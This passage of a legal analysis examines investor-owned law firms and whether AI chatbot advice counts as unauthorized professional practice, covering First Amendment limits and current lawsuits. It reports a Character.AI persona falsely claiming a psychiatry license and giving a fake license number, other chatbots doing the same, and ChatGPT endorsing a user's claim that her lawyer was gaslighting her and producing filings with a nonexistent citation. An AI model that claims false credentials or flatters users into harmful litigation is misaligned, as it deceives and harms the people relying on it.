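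*Crossing the Rubicon*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, describes a larger danger in private equity firms buying every stage of the mass-claims business, including the marketers, law firms and medical clinics. An investor who owned both the injured man's law firm and his clinic could profit twice from extra treatment, first by billing for it and then by using it to demand a larger settlement.

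Stanford Law School's *Regulatory Innovation at the Crossroads* notes the growing role of private equity and litigation financiers, who fund lawsuits for a share of the proceeds. Utah responded to the concentration of investor-owned firms in injury work by limiting which clients they could serve. Arizona treats such firms like any other law firm and does not restrict their areas of practice.

### Few complaints or many?

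The Stanford researchers who counted Utah's complaints also studied Arizona. In *Legal Innovation After Reform* (June 2025), Engstrom, Knowlton and Ricca concluded that consumer harm remained minimal. Only two Arizona firms had faced formal discipline, and the researchers regarded those cases as matters of procedure and oversight.

That description is too favorable. One firm received a reprimand and probation over its fee agreements and advertising. The other went on probation for failing, among other things, to handle clients' cases diligently, answer clients promptly and prevent unauthorized practice of law. A client whose lawyer neglects a claim can miss the deadline to sue, one of the harms Utah's program set out to count.

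In February 2026 Laura Gersony of The Arizona Republic reported that more than a dozen licensees had been accused of harming clients or breaking consumer protection laws. At least half of the licensees did business in other states, and only a tenth emphasized Arizona in their marketing. Arizona PBS's *Scrutiny grows over Arizona’s non-lawyer-owned law firms* (2026) summarizes her finding that legal loopholes had let some operators turn law firms into nationwide call centers.

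LawNext describes several of the cases:

- Alabama prosecutors are investigating a licensed firm's connection with an alleged scheme that "commoditized" car accident victims.
- A Texas woman accused a firm of bombarding her phone with illegal automated calls and texts, and the firm settled.
- A federal judge in California accused a firm of chasing a "quick buck" by persuading authors, on misleading terms, to abandon a class-action settlement.

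The Republic found that only two firms had received discipline, all of it mild, though a third might lose its license.

The two accounts differ mainly in their sources. The Stanford team relied on firms' applications and published disciplinary orders. An Alabama crash victim would appear in those orders only if she learned that the company on the billboard held an Arizona license and complained to the State Bar of Arizona, and the Bar then investigated and won a case. Gersony read court records and interviewed clients, so she could find people who had sued in their own states. Her method is instead biased toward finding harm, because it counts accusations, some of which may fail, and a reporter who looks for trouble will write about the worst firms.

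Neither method shows whether investor-owned firms harm clients more often than ordinary firms do. The Washington Times puts the accused at 10% of licensees, but nobody has published the equivalent share for lawyer-owned firms that seek injury claims through billboards and call centers. Natalie Knowlton, one of the Stanford researchers, made this point when LawNext asked her about the Republic's series.

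Official complaint figures suggest that Arizona's investor-owned firms draw fewer complaints than other lawyers, but this comparison is also weak. IAALS counted 24 charges, or allegations of wrongdoing, against the firms by May 2025, which is between five and six a year over a little more than four years. Arizona's 25,820 active lawyers drew 2,797 charges in 2023, about 11 for every 100 lawyers. At that rate, about 50 lawyers would draw as many charges a year as the firms did. The firms probably employed more than 50 lawyers, so their count looks low. But it would also look low if clients in other states complained to their own bar associations or courts, and more than half of the firms may have such clients.

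Taylor Bell, an Arizona ethics lawyer who sits on the licensing committee, says in the *ACJA Forum Comment* (2026) that complaints per lawyer are "markedly lower" at investor-owned firms, but gives no figures. Bell also sees the disciplinary cases as a sign that oversight works. Arizona's chief justice, Ann Timmer, was less confident about how much oversight the court could provide. "It's unrealistic to think that we can monitor people all the time," she told the Republic.

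A fair test would match investor-owned injury firms with lawyer-owned ones that spend similar amounts on advertising, then count the lawsuits, complaints and settlements in every state where they find clients. Researchers have made similar comparisons of medical practices.

### Arizona tightens its rules

Soon after the Republic's series, the Arizona Supreme Court's *Amending Arizona Code of Judicial Administration Section § 7-209* (2026), dated March 18, added two conditions. A license must "at least in part" serve the program's goals for people in Arizona, and the firm's lawyers must at least in part provide legal services. Bloomberg Law's *Arizona ABS Law Firms Face New Limits on Out-of-State Business* (2026) explains that a firm may no longer operate solely by referring clients to other lawyers.

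The State Bar wanted stricter wording, but the court's policy council approved the rules over its objections, Rippetoe (2026) reports in *Ariz. Judicial Council OKs ABS Rules Despite Bar Concerns*. Firms had written to defend the looser version. Rasa Legal argued that its $250 price depends on serving clients in many states, and that focusing on Arizona would force it to charge more. LegalZoom's law firm pointed out that no other Arizona firm has to show that it mainly serves Arizonans. Bell asked whether the bar was protecting consumers or its own market, a reasonable question given the bar's campaign against the auto clubs. But the Republic had documented people in Alabama and Texas who also had complaints, and protecting them does not raise Arizona lawyers' incomes.

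Because of the phrase "at least in part," a firm that referred 95 of every 100 clients and handled five itself could argue that it complied. But the Arizona Supreme Court has read the Arizona requirement strictly at least once. In *Alternative Business Structure Application of DMX Partners, LLC* (July 2026), it refused a license because the company had shown neither a sufficient link to Arizona nor a clear plan to improve access there. A divided committee had recommended approval.

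Other states have restricted the fee sharing that call-center firms depend on. Since January 2026 California has barred its lawyers from sharing fees with firms owned by nonlawyers. Law360's *Ill. Gov. Signs Bill Restricting PE Role In Legal Industry* reports a similar ban in Illinois, which also tries to limit law firms' use of management companies, which investors use in medicine. These laws threaten the referral business more directly than Arizona's new rules do, because a firm that cannot collect a share of the fee has little reason to advertise in the state. Tennessee's supreme court kept its ban on nonlawyer ownership on October 2, 2026, but left room to reconsider, according to Akers in *Tennessee Supreme Court denies private equity ownership of law firms*. Washington State is loosening its restrictions through a pilot program.

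### Longer records in England and Australia

England and Wales opened law firms to outside owners through the Legal Services Act 2007, and regulators issued the first licenses in 2011. Each firm must have a head of legal practice, whose job resembles that of Arizona's compliance lawyer, and a separate head of finance. The act also bars nonlawyer owners from causing the firm's lawyers to breach their professional duties. The act changed less than Arizona's reform in one respect, because English law had never reserved ordinary legal advice to lawyers. Only certain tasks, such as conducting a lawsuit, need authorization. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which licenses most of these firms, has since approved one built around AI.

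IAALS calls the Stanford findings on England "mixed" and gives two reasons for caution in applying them to the United States. The two countries started with very different rules, and the British government cut funding for legal aid while the reform was taking effect, so either could have caused a change in access. Complaint counts from before and after the reform are hard to compare because a new body, the Legal Ombudsman, took over consumer complaints in October 2010, a year before the first licenses.

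Nick Robinson, a legal scholar, studied both countries in *When Lawyers Don't Get All the Profits* (2016). He found that outside owners were also drawn to personal injury work there, and that claims about better access to justice were stronger than the evidence supported. The pattern in Arizona is therefore unlikely to be due only to its particular rules.

Australia has the better complaint data. In 2001, New South Wales let law firms incorporate and take outside owners if at least one director was a lawyer. The firms also had to set up "appropriate management systems" and grade themselves against ten objectives, such as avoiding conflicts of interest and communicating well with clients. *Regulating Law Firm Ethics Management* (Parker, Gordon and Mark, 2010) found that complaints against these firms fell by about two-thirds after they completed the self-assessment.

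This is one of the few before-and-after comparisons anywhere, but it measures the effect of self-assessment, not of outside ownership. Most of the firms were small and still owned by their lawyers. Mark was also the regulator who ran the scheme. The result suggests that an inexpensive duty on the whole firm can reduce complaints, which gives some support to Arizona's twice-yearly audits.

The best-known Australian firm shows a different risk, that of business failure. Slater and Gordon, a personal injury firm, sold shares to the public in 2007 and told investors that its lawyers owed their first duty to the court and their second to clients, with shareholders third. In 2015 it paid about £637 million for a British claims business that proved to be worth far less. The share price collapsed, the firm's lenders took control in 2017, and the investors lost most of their money. The collapse is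 poor evidence that shareholders had corrupted the firm's legal advice.

### Germany keeps investors out

Much of Europe allows some nonlawyer ownership of law firms but limits it more than Arizona does. The Stanford Center, drawing on a 2016 American Bar Association memorandum, lists caps on nonlawyer ownership of 49% in Scotland, 33% in Italy, 25% in Spain and 10% in Denmark. Germany allowed lawyers to share ownership with members of certain other professions who worked in the firm, but not with anyone who only invested money.

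A small Munich firm, Halmer, challenged that rule. In 2021 its founder sold 51% of the shares to an Austrian company that was not entitled to give legal advice. The firm rewrote its articles so that only lawyers could manage it. The Munich bar revoked its registration anyway, and a Bavarian court asked the EU Court of Justice whether EU law allowed the revocation. In December 2024, in case C-295/23, the Court of Justice held that it did.

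The court accepted that the rule restricted the free movement of capital, but found this justified by the need to protect lawyers' independence. Lawyers also want to earn money, but professional rules restrain them and do not bind an outside investor. An investor disappointed with its return might press the firm to cut costs or pursue more profitable kinds of cases. Even without the power to give orders, a threat to withdraw its money could be enough. Germany was therefore entitled to decide that promises in the firm's articles gave too little protection.

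California's attorney general makes a similar argument about doctors who know that a management company can replace them. Both objections are to the investor's power itself, so a regulator need not prove that anyone used it. They also share a weakness, since the judgment rests on what investors could be expected to do and the court did not require proof that Halmer had served any client badly. The court's adviser, the Advocate General, had found the German rules inconsistent. The judgment also leaves other EU countries free to admit investors.

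### Which of the 1910 fears came true

The evidence best supports the New York court's fear, in the Co-operative Law Company case, of a business run to make money for stockholders. The robocalls, the pressure on authors to leave a settlement and the alleged scheme in Alabama all concern finding clients and signing them up. The court also worried that the company's owners might know no law and have no connection with its clients. One Arizona licensee, a national injury firm, belongs to Joe Gorga, a reality television star from New Jersey who is not a lawyer and has no connection to Arizona.

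There is much less evidence for the court's main fear, that a lawyer on a company's payroll would sacrifice the client's interests to the employer's. None of the accusations LawNext describes involves a lawyer who settled a case cheaply on an owner's orders, but this is only weak reassurance because, as in Utah, clients would rarely find out. The Stanford researchers found that lawyers remained central to the firms' work, though the unauthorized practice at one disciplined firm suggests that some laypeople did work reserved for lawyers.

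The 1910 court was partly right about accountability. Arizona has shown that a state can license a company, audit it and reprimand the lawyer responsible for it, none of which the court considered. But Arizona's regulators have used these powers sparingly, and the people with the most serious complaints often live in states where the Arizona license has no legal effect.

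## When does a model's answer count as practicing a profession?

Arizona never had to decide whether software can practice law, because a licensed lawyer still had to advise each client. When a company's chatbot answers people without a licensed professional, the first question is whether its answers count as practice. If they don't, the company needs no license, and most of the corporate practice ban does not apply to it. American courts consider whether the advice fits one person's facts, whether the client has a relationship of reliance with the adviser, whether the adviser claims to be licensed or expert, and whether anyone pays. States weigh these factors differently, and most precedents concern books and fairly simple programs.

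### Four tests and two questions

In New York, practicing law includes "the rendering of legal advice and opinions directed to particular clients." This definition was central to *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Stacey Marz, the administrative director of Alaska's courts, describes legal advice as recommending a course of action, according to *How AI-powered access to justice is impacting unauthorized practice of law regulations* (Butler, 2026).

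Both of the injured man's questions invite an answer of this kind, such as advice to stay on the tablets or to refuse the $18,000. Softer wording makes little difference, because "most people with bills like yours would refuse" is still a recommendation.

A relationship of reliance is harder to find. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), a case about a newsletter publisher who had lost his registration as an investment adviser, Justice Byron White described a professional as someone who takes a client's affairs "personally in hand." A publisher addresses anyone who subscribes. If the man asks once about his gums, the exchange resembles a letter to a health columnist, but it resembles treatment if he has logged every dose in an app for six weeks and changes the dose on its instructions. Asking once what a release means likewise differs from having an app read the insurer's letters and draft his replies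 for months.

Whether a company breaks the rule against holding out depends on what it claims. A chatbot that presents itself as a nurse or an attorney breaks the rule whatever advice it gives, but one that presents itself as software does not. A name like "your AI lawyer" is a borderline case, because some customers might take it literally.

Whether an answer counts as practicing a profession seldom depends on payment. The District of Columbia's counseling law, which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered in *Brokamp v. District of Columbia* (2026), covers counseling "with or without compensation," and West Virginia's definition of legal practice is similar. The volunteers in *Upsolve* planned to charge nothing, and everyone in the case agreed that their advice would break New York law. Making a chatbot free would not exempt it in those places.

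Taken literally, a rule against advice fitted to a person's circumstances would also apply to a neighbor who looks at the man's bills and tells him not to sign. The District of Columbia avoids this result in health care by exempting people who do not hold themselves out as practicing a regulated occupation, including clergy and family caregivers. Elsewhere, prosecutors ignore the neighbor. A company that offers a chatbot to the public cannot count on the same leniency, because it provides an organized service to strangers.

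### A probate book and a family lawyer on disc

Courts first distinguished information from advice in cases about books. *When technology & regulation clash* (Markovich, 2026) mentions a popular nineteenth-century guide called *Every Man His Own Lawyer*. The leading case came much later and concerned Norman Dacey, a Connecticut estate planner who was not a lawyer. His best seller *How to Avoid Probate!* explained how to use trusts to keep property out of the court process that settles a dead person's estate, and it supplied the forms.

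The New York County Lawyers' Association took Dacey to court, and a state appeals court ruled that he had practiced law and barred sales of the book in New York. In 1967 the state's highest court reversed that decision and adopted the opinion of the lower court's dissenting judge, who had defined legal practice as advising "a particular person in a particular situation." Dacey had never met his readers, and they had no relationship of trust with him.

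A year earlier, Connecticut's supreme court had upheld an order against Dacey himself for preparing wills and trusts for individual customers. He could lawfully publish in a book the same knowledge that he could not lawfully apply to a customer's estate. Under this rule, a book could include a worksheet for the injured man to add up his losses and advise every reader to refuse any offer below the total, as long as readers applied the advice to their own cases.

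Software can fit a legal form to the user's situation. Parsons Technology's program Quicken Family Lawyer contained more than a hundred forms. It asked the user questions, skipped those that did not apply, and changed the document's wording to match the answers. A Texas committee that polices the unauthorized practice of law sued. In January 1999 a federal judge in Dallas held that the program went beyond a form book and that unauthorized practice under Texas law did not require contact between two people. He barred the program's sale in the state.

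The Texas legislature responded within months by exempting books, forms, software and websites from the definition of legal practice, provided that they state clearly and conspicuously that they are no substitute for an attorney's advice. A federal appeals court then set aside the ban on the program. Markovich notes that the exemption is still in force. No higher court rejected the judge's reading of the old statute, so the episode shows only that a legislature can overrule such a reading.

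### Bankruptcy software and LegalZoom

The clearest ruling against software is *In re Reynoso* (2007), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jayson Reynoso paid $219 to use a website that prepared bankruptcy petitions. He entered his debts, income and property. The program chose where to list each item and which exemptions to claim so that he could keep some of his property, and it supplied the legal citations. The site also advertised that its software knew the law.

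The Ninth Circuit held that the site's operator had practiced law without a license under California law. It described the service as personalized counsel, even though a machine produced it. The judges based their ruling on the combination of tailored choices and claims of expertise, and they did not decide whether offering more limited software would count as practicing law.

By that reasoning, an accident-claims app that tells an injured user to refuse a settlement offer and advertises its legal expertise would likely count as practicing law in California. A general chatbot that warns users to consult a lawyer makes no such claim of expertise, but its answers may be more closely tailored to the user than anything Reynoso received. A court would have to decide how much the missing claim matters.

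*Janson v. LegalZoom* (2011) was a Missouri class action against an online document company. Customers answered questions on LegalZoom's website, software put their answers into a template, and employees checked the result for completeness and spelling before mailing it. Missouri already allowed companies to sell blank forms with general instructions, but the federal judge thought LegalZoom's service was different because customers bought a finished document instead of filling in a form themselves. She refused to dismiss the claim that preparing these documents was unauthorized practice of law, and LegalZoom settled before trial.

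LegalZoom did better in other states. South Carolina's supreme court found its practices lawful. In North Carolina, the company sued the state bar, partly under antitrust law, and the dispute ended in a settlement and legislation that let it operate. Markovich, who runs a trade association for legal technology companies, presents the lawsuits as resistance to competition and points out that the class actions claimed large damages without alleging specific harm to customers. The bar's fight with the auto clubs followed a similar pattern. Neither history shows that the software gave good advice, since a customer with a defective will may die before anyone notices the defect.

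Few of these disputes produced a final ruling. After the US Supreme Court allowed companies to put class action waivers in arbitration clauses in 2011, LegalZoom began using them, which made another case like *Janson* harder to bring. Some firms have never gone to court. Colin Rule, who runs an online dispute resolution company, said in the webinar Butler describes that he left a market immediately after a state bar sent him a letter about unauthorized practice.

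### Supplying lawyers and replacing them

An app can break the rules even when licensed lawyers do all the legal work. TIKD, a Florida company founded by a nonlawyer, let drivers upload a photo of a traffic ticket and pay a fixed price below the fine. The company paid an independent Florida lawyer a flat fee to handle each case and covered any fine the driver still owed.

In *Florida Bar v. TIKD* (2021), the Florida Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that TIKD had engaged in the unauthorized practice of law. The majority worried that a nonlawyer business could not judge the quality of the legal work it sold, was not bound by lawyers' ethics rules, and had a financial interest in how the lawyers handled the tickets. The dissenters thought TIKD supplied a business service and left the practice of law to lawyers. The majority's reasoning closely follows New York's 1910 opinion. In Florida, a company that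 paid outside lawyers to check its chatbot's advice on the $18,000 offer could therefore still be practicing law, because it would be selling their services for a fixed price under its own name.

*Lola v. Skadden* (2015) suggests the opposite. David Lola, a lawyer, reviewed documents in North Carolina for a large law firm at $25 an hour and sued for overtime. Lawyers who are practicing law cannot claim overtime under federal rules. Lola said he only sorted documents into categories the firm had chosen and used no legal judgment. The Second Circuit let his suit proceed, noting that both sides agreed that someone doing tasks a machine could perform entirely is not practicing law. The case later settled.

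In a 2015 wage case, the Second Circuit treated a machine's ability to do a task as a sign that the task involved no judgment. The court did not make this a general rule. If courts did, legal practice would shrink with every improvement in AI. Once a model could draft a demand letter, drafting one would no longer count as practicing law, even for an unlicensed person who did it badly by hand. Current models can also produce advice tailored to a person's facts, so a machine's ability to do a task no longer shows that the task needs no judgment.

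### "Not a person"

Many unauthorized practice rules forbid an unlicensed person from practicing. Cathy Cunningham, an editor at Thomson Reuters whom Butler quotes, infers that AI cannot break them "because AI is not a person." OpenAI argued along these lines in May 2026, when it asked a federal court in Chicago to dismiss a suit by the insurer Nippon Life. According to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster, the company said ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill."

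Cunningham is right about the model, but the company behind it is a legal person, as Nathanael Player, director of the self-help center of Utah's courts, replied. Player added that nobody yet knows whether the law imposes any consequence on the company. According to Kalish's *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (2026), Nippon Life's lawyers likewise say that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT. New York's section 495 expressly applies to corporations. Illinois has banned corporations from practicing law since 1917, and Kalish thinks that ban is the obvious fit, but Nippon Life sued under an older statute written for unlicensed individuals.

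A better version of the argument is that nobody exercised any judgment. OpenAI's engineers have never heard of the injured man, and the model has no license to lose and perhaps no judgment in the legal sense. On this view, nobody practiced law by producing the advice. The judge in *Janson* rejected a similar argument, reasoning that a computer could prepare a legal document only because humans had programmed it with legal rules. Her reasoning fits language models less well, because nobody at the company wrote a rule for choosing between a settlement and a lawsuit. The model learned from large amounts of text and general training.

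The Ninth Circuit's approach in *Reynoso* avoids this difficulty because it depends on what the customer received, not on who formed the judgment. It also fits the purpose of the rules better. Kalish cites an 1841 Illinois case in which the court said that the license requirement protected clients from "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders." A client who loses a claim through bad advice suffers the same loss whether the adviser was a person or a program. If practice required human judgment, a company could escape the rules by dismissing the lawyers who checked its answers, which would leave customers with less protection.

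OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT is "a helpful tool" that advances access to justice, and Kalish accuses the company of wanting it both ways. A tool can be helpful without having legal skill, as a legal dictionary is. But a company that advertises how well its model handles people's own legal problems will find it harder to argue that the model has no legal skill.

The company could argue instead that the user is doing the legal work. People may represent themselves, and a man who uses a chatbot to value his own claim could be compared to a reader of Dacey's book. The comparison works if he asks how courts value a broken leg and calculates the amount himself, but it works badly if he asks whether to sign a settlement and follows the answer. Kalish notes that the exemption for people who represent themselves does not cover those who help them. In his view, a friend who gave the same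 advice as ChatGPT did in the Nippon Life case would plainly have broken the law.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the line between legal information and unauthorized practice depends on what a system is built to do, not on its accuracy or its disclaimers. This test works well for an accident-claims app that collects a user's bills and returns a recommendation, but it is harder to apply to a general chatbot built to answer almost anything. It could still be useful if courts asked whether the developer had trained the model to give only general information when someone asked for a decision about a case.

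### Does free speech protect the answer?

Even when advice counts as practice, the First Amendment may limit a state's power to forbid it. A court first decides whether the law, as applied to the case, restricts speech or only conduct, such as surgery. If it restricts speech based on its topic or message, the court applies strict scrutiny, which requires the law to serve a compelling purpose and restrict as little speech as possible. Laws usually fail this test. If the restriction doesn't depend on topic or message, the court applies intermediate scrutiny, which allows the law to burden somewhat more speech than necessary, but not substantially more.

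For years some courts gave "professional speech" less protection than other speech. The US Supreme Court refused to recognize that category in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices that California required pregnancy centers to display. It still allowed weaker review of laws that require businesses to disclose uncontroversial facts in their commercial speech and laws that regulate professional conduct that happens to involve speech.

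The U.S. Supreme Court applied that ruling to therapy in *Chiles v. Salazar*. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado, used only talk therapy. A 2019 state law barred counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity but allowed them to support a minor's gender transition. On March 31, 2026, the Court ruled 8–1 that the law, as applied to her, restricted speech based on viewpoint and needed much stricter review than the lower courts had given it. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that states may regulate medical treatment even when a professional delivers it in words.

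The ruling leaves professional licensing in place. The majority observed that licensing laws have traditionally set the qualifications a person needs, not what a professional must think. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote that a law restricting the content of health care advice without favoring one viewpoint would raise a harder question, which the Court did not have to decide yet.

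NetChoice, a technology industry group, reads *Chiles* as blocking laws that bar AI systems from making certain recommendations. That is plausible for a law that let chatbots take only one side on a contested treatment. It is much less plausible for a rule against advising individual patients without a license, because that rule applies whether the advice is to continue a blood thinner or to stop it. The Court also based its ruling on an individual's right to decide how to speak, and did not consider whether a model's output is anyone's speech.

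### Volunteers, therapists and a newspaper psychologist

The case closest to the injured man's settlement question concerns volunteers in New York. Debt collection accounts for about a quarter of the lawsuits in the state's courts, and defendants fail to appear in 70% to 90% of them. New York offers defendants a one-page checkbox form, but it uses terms such as "laches" (an objection that the other side waited too long). The nonprofit Upsolve wanted to train nonlawyers to tell people which boxes applied to them.

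The state's attorney general argued that the law regulated the mental work of applying legal knowledge to a client's facts, which happens before anyone speaks. The Second Circuit disagreed, reasoning that New York would not prosecute a volunteer who worked out the right answer and kept it to himself, so in practice the law restricted speech. But the court found the law content-neutral because it applied equally to people advising creditors and debtors, and sent the case back for review under intermediate scrutiny.

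Kaplan (2026) dismissed the suit in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* on March 6, 2026. *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reprints the opinion at length. Kaplan accepted that New York could require less training than a full law license. That concession might have defeated the rule under strict scrutiny, but under intermediate scrutiny the choice belonged to the legislature.

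Judge Kaplan held that Upsolve's assurance that its volunteers would give reliable advice was "beside the point," because the law has to work for everyone who might want to advise people being sued. On that reasoning, a company could not win an exemption by showing that its model outperforms lawyers on a test. He also said that Upsolve could publish its whole training guide online, including its advice on when to raise each defense. But a chatbot that took a defendant through the same guide question by question could be unlawful, even if the defendant might check the same boxes either way.

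The judge drew the distinction because people are most likely to rely on advice about their own case. That reason is sensible, but it is not a finding that Upsolve's volunteers would do harm. South Carolina's supreme court took a more practical approach in 2024, when it let the NAACP train volunteers to advise tenants facing eviction. Hickey's *Access to Justice, AI, and the Unauthorized Practice of Law* reports that the court approved the program for three years, relying on lawyers' supervision and a promise to share data on the results.

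The Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's case in March 2026. Upsolve then appealed Judge Kaplan's dismissal, and Berry and Greenberg (2026) supported the appeal in June in *Brief for Amicus Curiae Cato Institute in Support of Plaintiffs-Appellants and Reversal*. Kaplan ruled 25 days before *Chiles* was decided, so the Second Circuit now has to consider what *Chiles* changes.

Courts have split on whether states can require a license for talk therapy by video. Elizabeth Brokamp, a counselor licensed in Virginia, wanted to treat clients in New York and the District of Columbia by video. In 2023 the Second Circuit ruled against her in the New York case, finding the license rule content-neutral. In June 2026, after *Chiles*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the District's license requirement violated the First Amendment as applied to her, even under intermediate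 scrutiny. That case was on appeal in November 2026, according to Reason's *Does the First Amendment protect the right to practice therapy without a license?* (2026). Brokamp's lawyers, who also represent Upsolve, argue that license requirements are unconstitutional for every occupation that consists of speech, including law.

In medicine, the most recent ruling favored the state. Two doctors licensed outside New Jersey and three residents challenged the state's rule that doctors need a New Jersey license to treat patients there by telemedicine. Hardiman (2026), writing for the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, called the issues "important and thorny." In an extract on Law.co, the court treats the doctors' diagnoses and advice as speech and cites *Chiles*. It still upheld the license requirement on August 31, 2026, according to Brach Eichler's *Third Circuit Upholds New Jersey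 Physician Licensure Requirement for Provision of Telemedicine* (2026).

These doctors and Brokamp already held a license somewhere, and Brokamp also had a doctorate in her field. A company relying on a model would have neither, so it might gain little even if Brokamp wins on appeal.

History could also matter, because the Supreme Court leaves room for restrictions on speech that have a long tradition. But it demands persuasive evidence, and it noted in *Chiles* that the first state bill to license counselors passed only in 1976. Rules about lawyers are older but varied widely. Kalish points out that an 1842 New Hampshire law let every citizen over 21 practice law and that Indiana's 1851 constitution gave every voter that right. Illinois was already restricting who could sign court papers. A state would therefore find it easier to show a tradition of controlling who appears in court than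 of controlling who may advise someone to refuse a settlement.

A federal court has limited a state's power to regulate advice when the adviser and the reader have no continuing relationship. John Rosemond, a North Carolina psychologist, answered parents' letters in a syndicated newspaper column. Kentucky's psychology board objected to a column advising parents about their teenage son, because Rosemond had no Kentucky license. In *Rosemond v. Markham* (2015), the judge ruled that answering a letter in a newspaper did not create a professional relationship and that Kentucky could not suppress the column.

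The judge relied partly on the professional speech category that the Supreme Court rejected three years later, but the result probably still stands because the later cases protect such speech more strongly. A chatbot is only partly comparable to Rosemond's column. The injured man asks about his own case, as the parents did, but the chatbot answers him privately, can ask for his blood test before it replies, and can revise its advice the next day.

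### Claiming a license and giving advice

The District of Columbia's counseling law contains two separate prohibitions. The first, called a practice act, bars anyone from practicing counseling without a license. The second, called a title act, bars anyone without a license from using the title "licensed professional counselor" or a similar one to suggest that they practice professional counseling. Brokamp challenged only the practice act. The District's board had told her that she would need a D.C. license even if she told clients she didn't have one and called her service just "counseling."

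A rule against false claims of licensure is much easier to defend under the First Amendment than a practice act. If an app tells the injured man that a licensed attorney is advising him when none is, the state can treat the claim much like fraud, which the Supreme Court has long placed outside the usual protection. Misleading advertising isn't protected either. The rule also lets the company give the same advice under an honest label. A practice act bars accurate advice along with bad advice, so the state has to justify the restriction once a court classifies the advice as speech.

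The First Amendment also limits rules about professional titles. The Supreme Court has never accepted that all false statements are unprotected, and in 2012 it struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about military medals. A title rule is therefore easier to defend if it forbids lies that mislead clients. A state also may not forbid a true title. Kentucky also objected to Rosemond being called a psychologist, but he held a North Carolina license, and the judge ruled in his favor on that point too.

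A title rule would not protect a patient from an honestly labeled chatbot that tells him to double his dose. The main alternative is to let the patient sue after he is injured. In *Chiles* the Supreme Court distinguished Colorado's law from malpractice claims, in which a patient must prove that the professional breached a duty of care and caused an injury. Those requirements restrict speech less than a ban does. But a malpractice claim assumes that the adviser owed the patient a professional's duty of care, and a company that denies practicing medicine will also deny owing that duty.

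## What have the lawsuits against AI companies established so far?

Several patients, an insurer and a state medical board are suing AI companies, alleging that a chatbot practiced a profession without a license. No court appears to have ruled on that question yet, and most of the facts below are allegations not yet tested at trial. The only completed enforcement action, over a "robot lawyer," ended in a settlement about advertising.

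### Emilie, doctor of psychiatry

Character Technologies runs Character.AI, where users create chatbots with personalities for other users to talk to. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed against the company on May 1 for the state's medical board, the case began when a state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account and searched for "psychiatry". He picked a character called Emilie from the many results. Its description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

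The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The chatbot mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess him for medication, and it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years of practice and a British license. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed a license there too and gave a false license number. By mid-April, users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times.

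*The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI* (2026), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law center at Harvard, explains that Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act covers both people who practice medicine without a license and people who represent themselves as doctors. The board relies on the second provision, a theory known as "holding out." A judge could therefore rule for the state because the chatbot claimed a license, without deciding whether its remarks about depression were medical practice. The Act also lets the board seek an injunction without an injured patient, and the board does not allege any injury or argue that the answers were clinically wrong. The center thinks this is the first time a state medical board has used a medical practice act against a chatbot.

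Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a prominent disclaimer, according to the law firm Dechert (2026). It argues that a user who knows this cannot reasonably claim to have relied on what a character tells him. That defense would work better against a patient seeking damages, who would have to show that he believed the advice, than against the board, whose case does not depend on anyone's belief.

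The fiction argument still has some force, because an actor who plays a surgeon on television is not holding himself out as one. The investigator had also created a character for the chat, so the company can argue that both sides were playing roles. But a television viewer cannot describe his symptoms to the actor and be offered an assessment, and a question about a license in the user's home state sounds like an attempt to find out what is real.

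A user created Emilie, but the state argues that the company practices medicine by allowing such a character to talk to the public. The false license number also came up in conversation, which suggests that the company's model generated it. The state is seeking a preliminary injunction, and there are no reports of a ruling.

Spotlight PA, a news organization, ran a similar test on other services. A reporter using ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots chose a ready-made character or described a doctor for the software to play, then listed invented symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* that chatbots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when prompted. Because the reporter sometimes asked for a doctor, the test shows that such claims are easy to obtain,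 but not how often users come across them by accident.

The Petrie-Flom Center expects cases like Emilie's to be rare, because companies have good reason to stop their chatbots from claiming to be licensed. The Spotlight PA test, a month after Pennsylvania sued, suggests that role-playing services had been slow to do so. The center is more convincing when it argues that a win for Pennsylvania would settle little about chatbots that claim no license.

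### An insurer sues over its opponent's chatbot

Graciela Dela Torre received long-term disability benefits through her employer's policy with Nippon Life Insurance Company of America until the insurer ended them in November 2021. She sued, and in January 2024 she accepted a payment, released the company from all related claims and agreed to a dismissal that barred her from suing over them again. The rest of this account comes mainly from Nippon Life (2026), the complaint the insurer filed against OpenAI in a Chicago federal court on March 4.

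A year after the settlement, Dela Torre asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he said it was impossible. She uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and its answer was yes. She fired her lawyers and filed a motion, drafted by ChatGPT, to reopen the case. The judge refused in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit." Dela Torre kept filing and brought Nippon Life into a second lawsuit, where she has submitted 44 motions and similar requests. One of her filings cited a court decision that does not exist.

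Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practicing law without a license, interfering with the settlement and helping Dela Torre abuse the court process. It wants about $300,000 for legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order forbidding OpenAI to practice law in Illinois. The order could cost OpenAI far more than the damages, since the company might have to stop ChatGPT from advising anyone in the state on a legal problem.

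It is doubtful whether Nippon Life can sue over the missing license. If the man with the broken leg signed the release for $18,000 and then used a chatbot to try to undo it, the other driver's insurer would be in Nippon Life's position. It would have to pay lawyers to defend against a claim it had already settled, but would not have received any bad advice itself.

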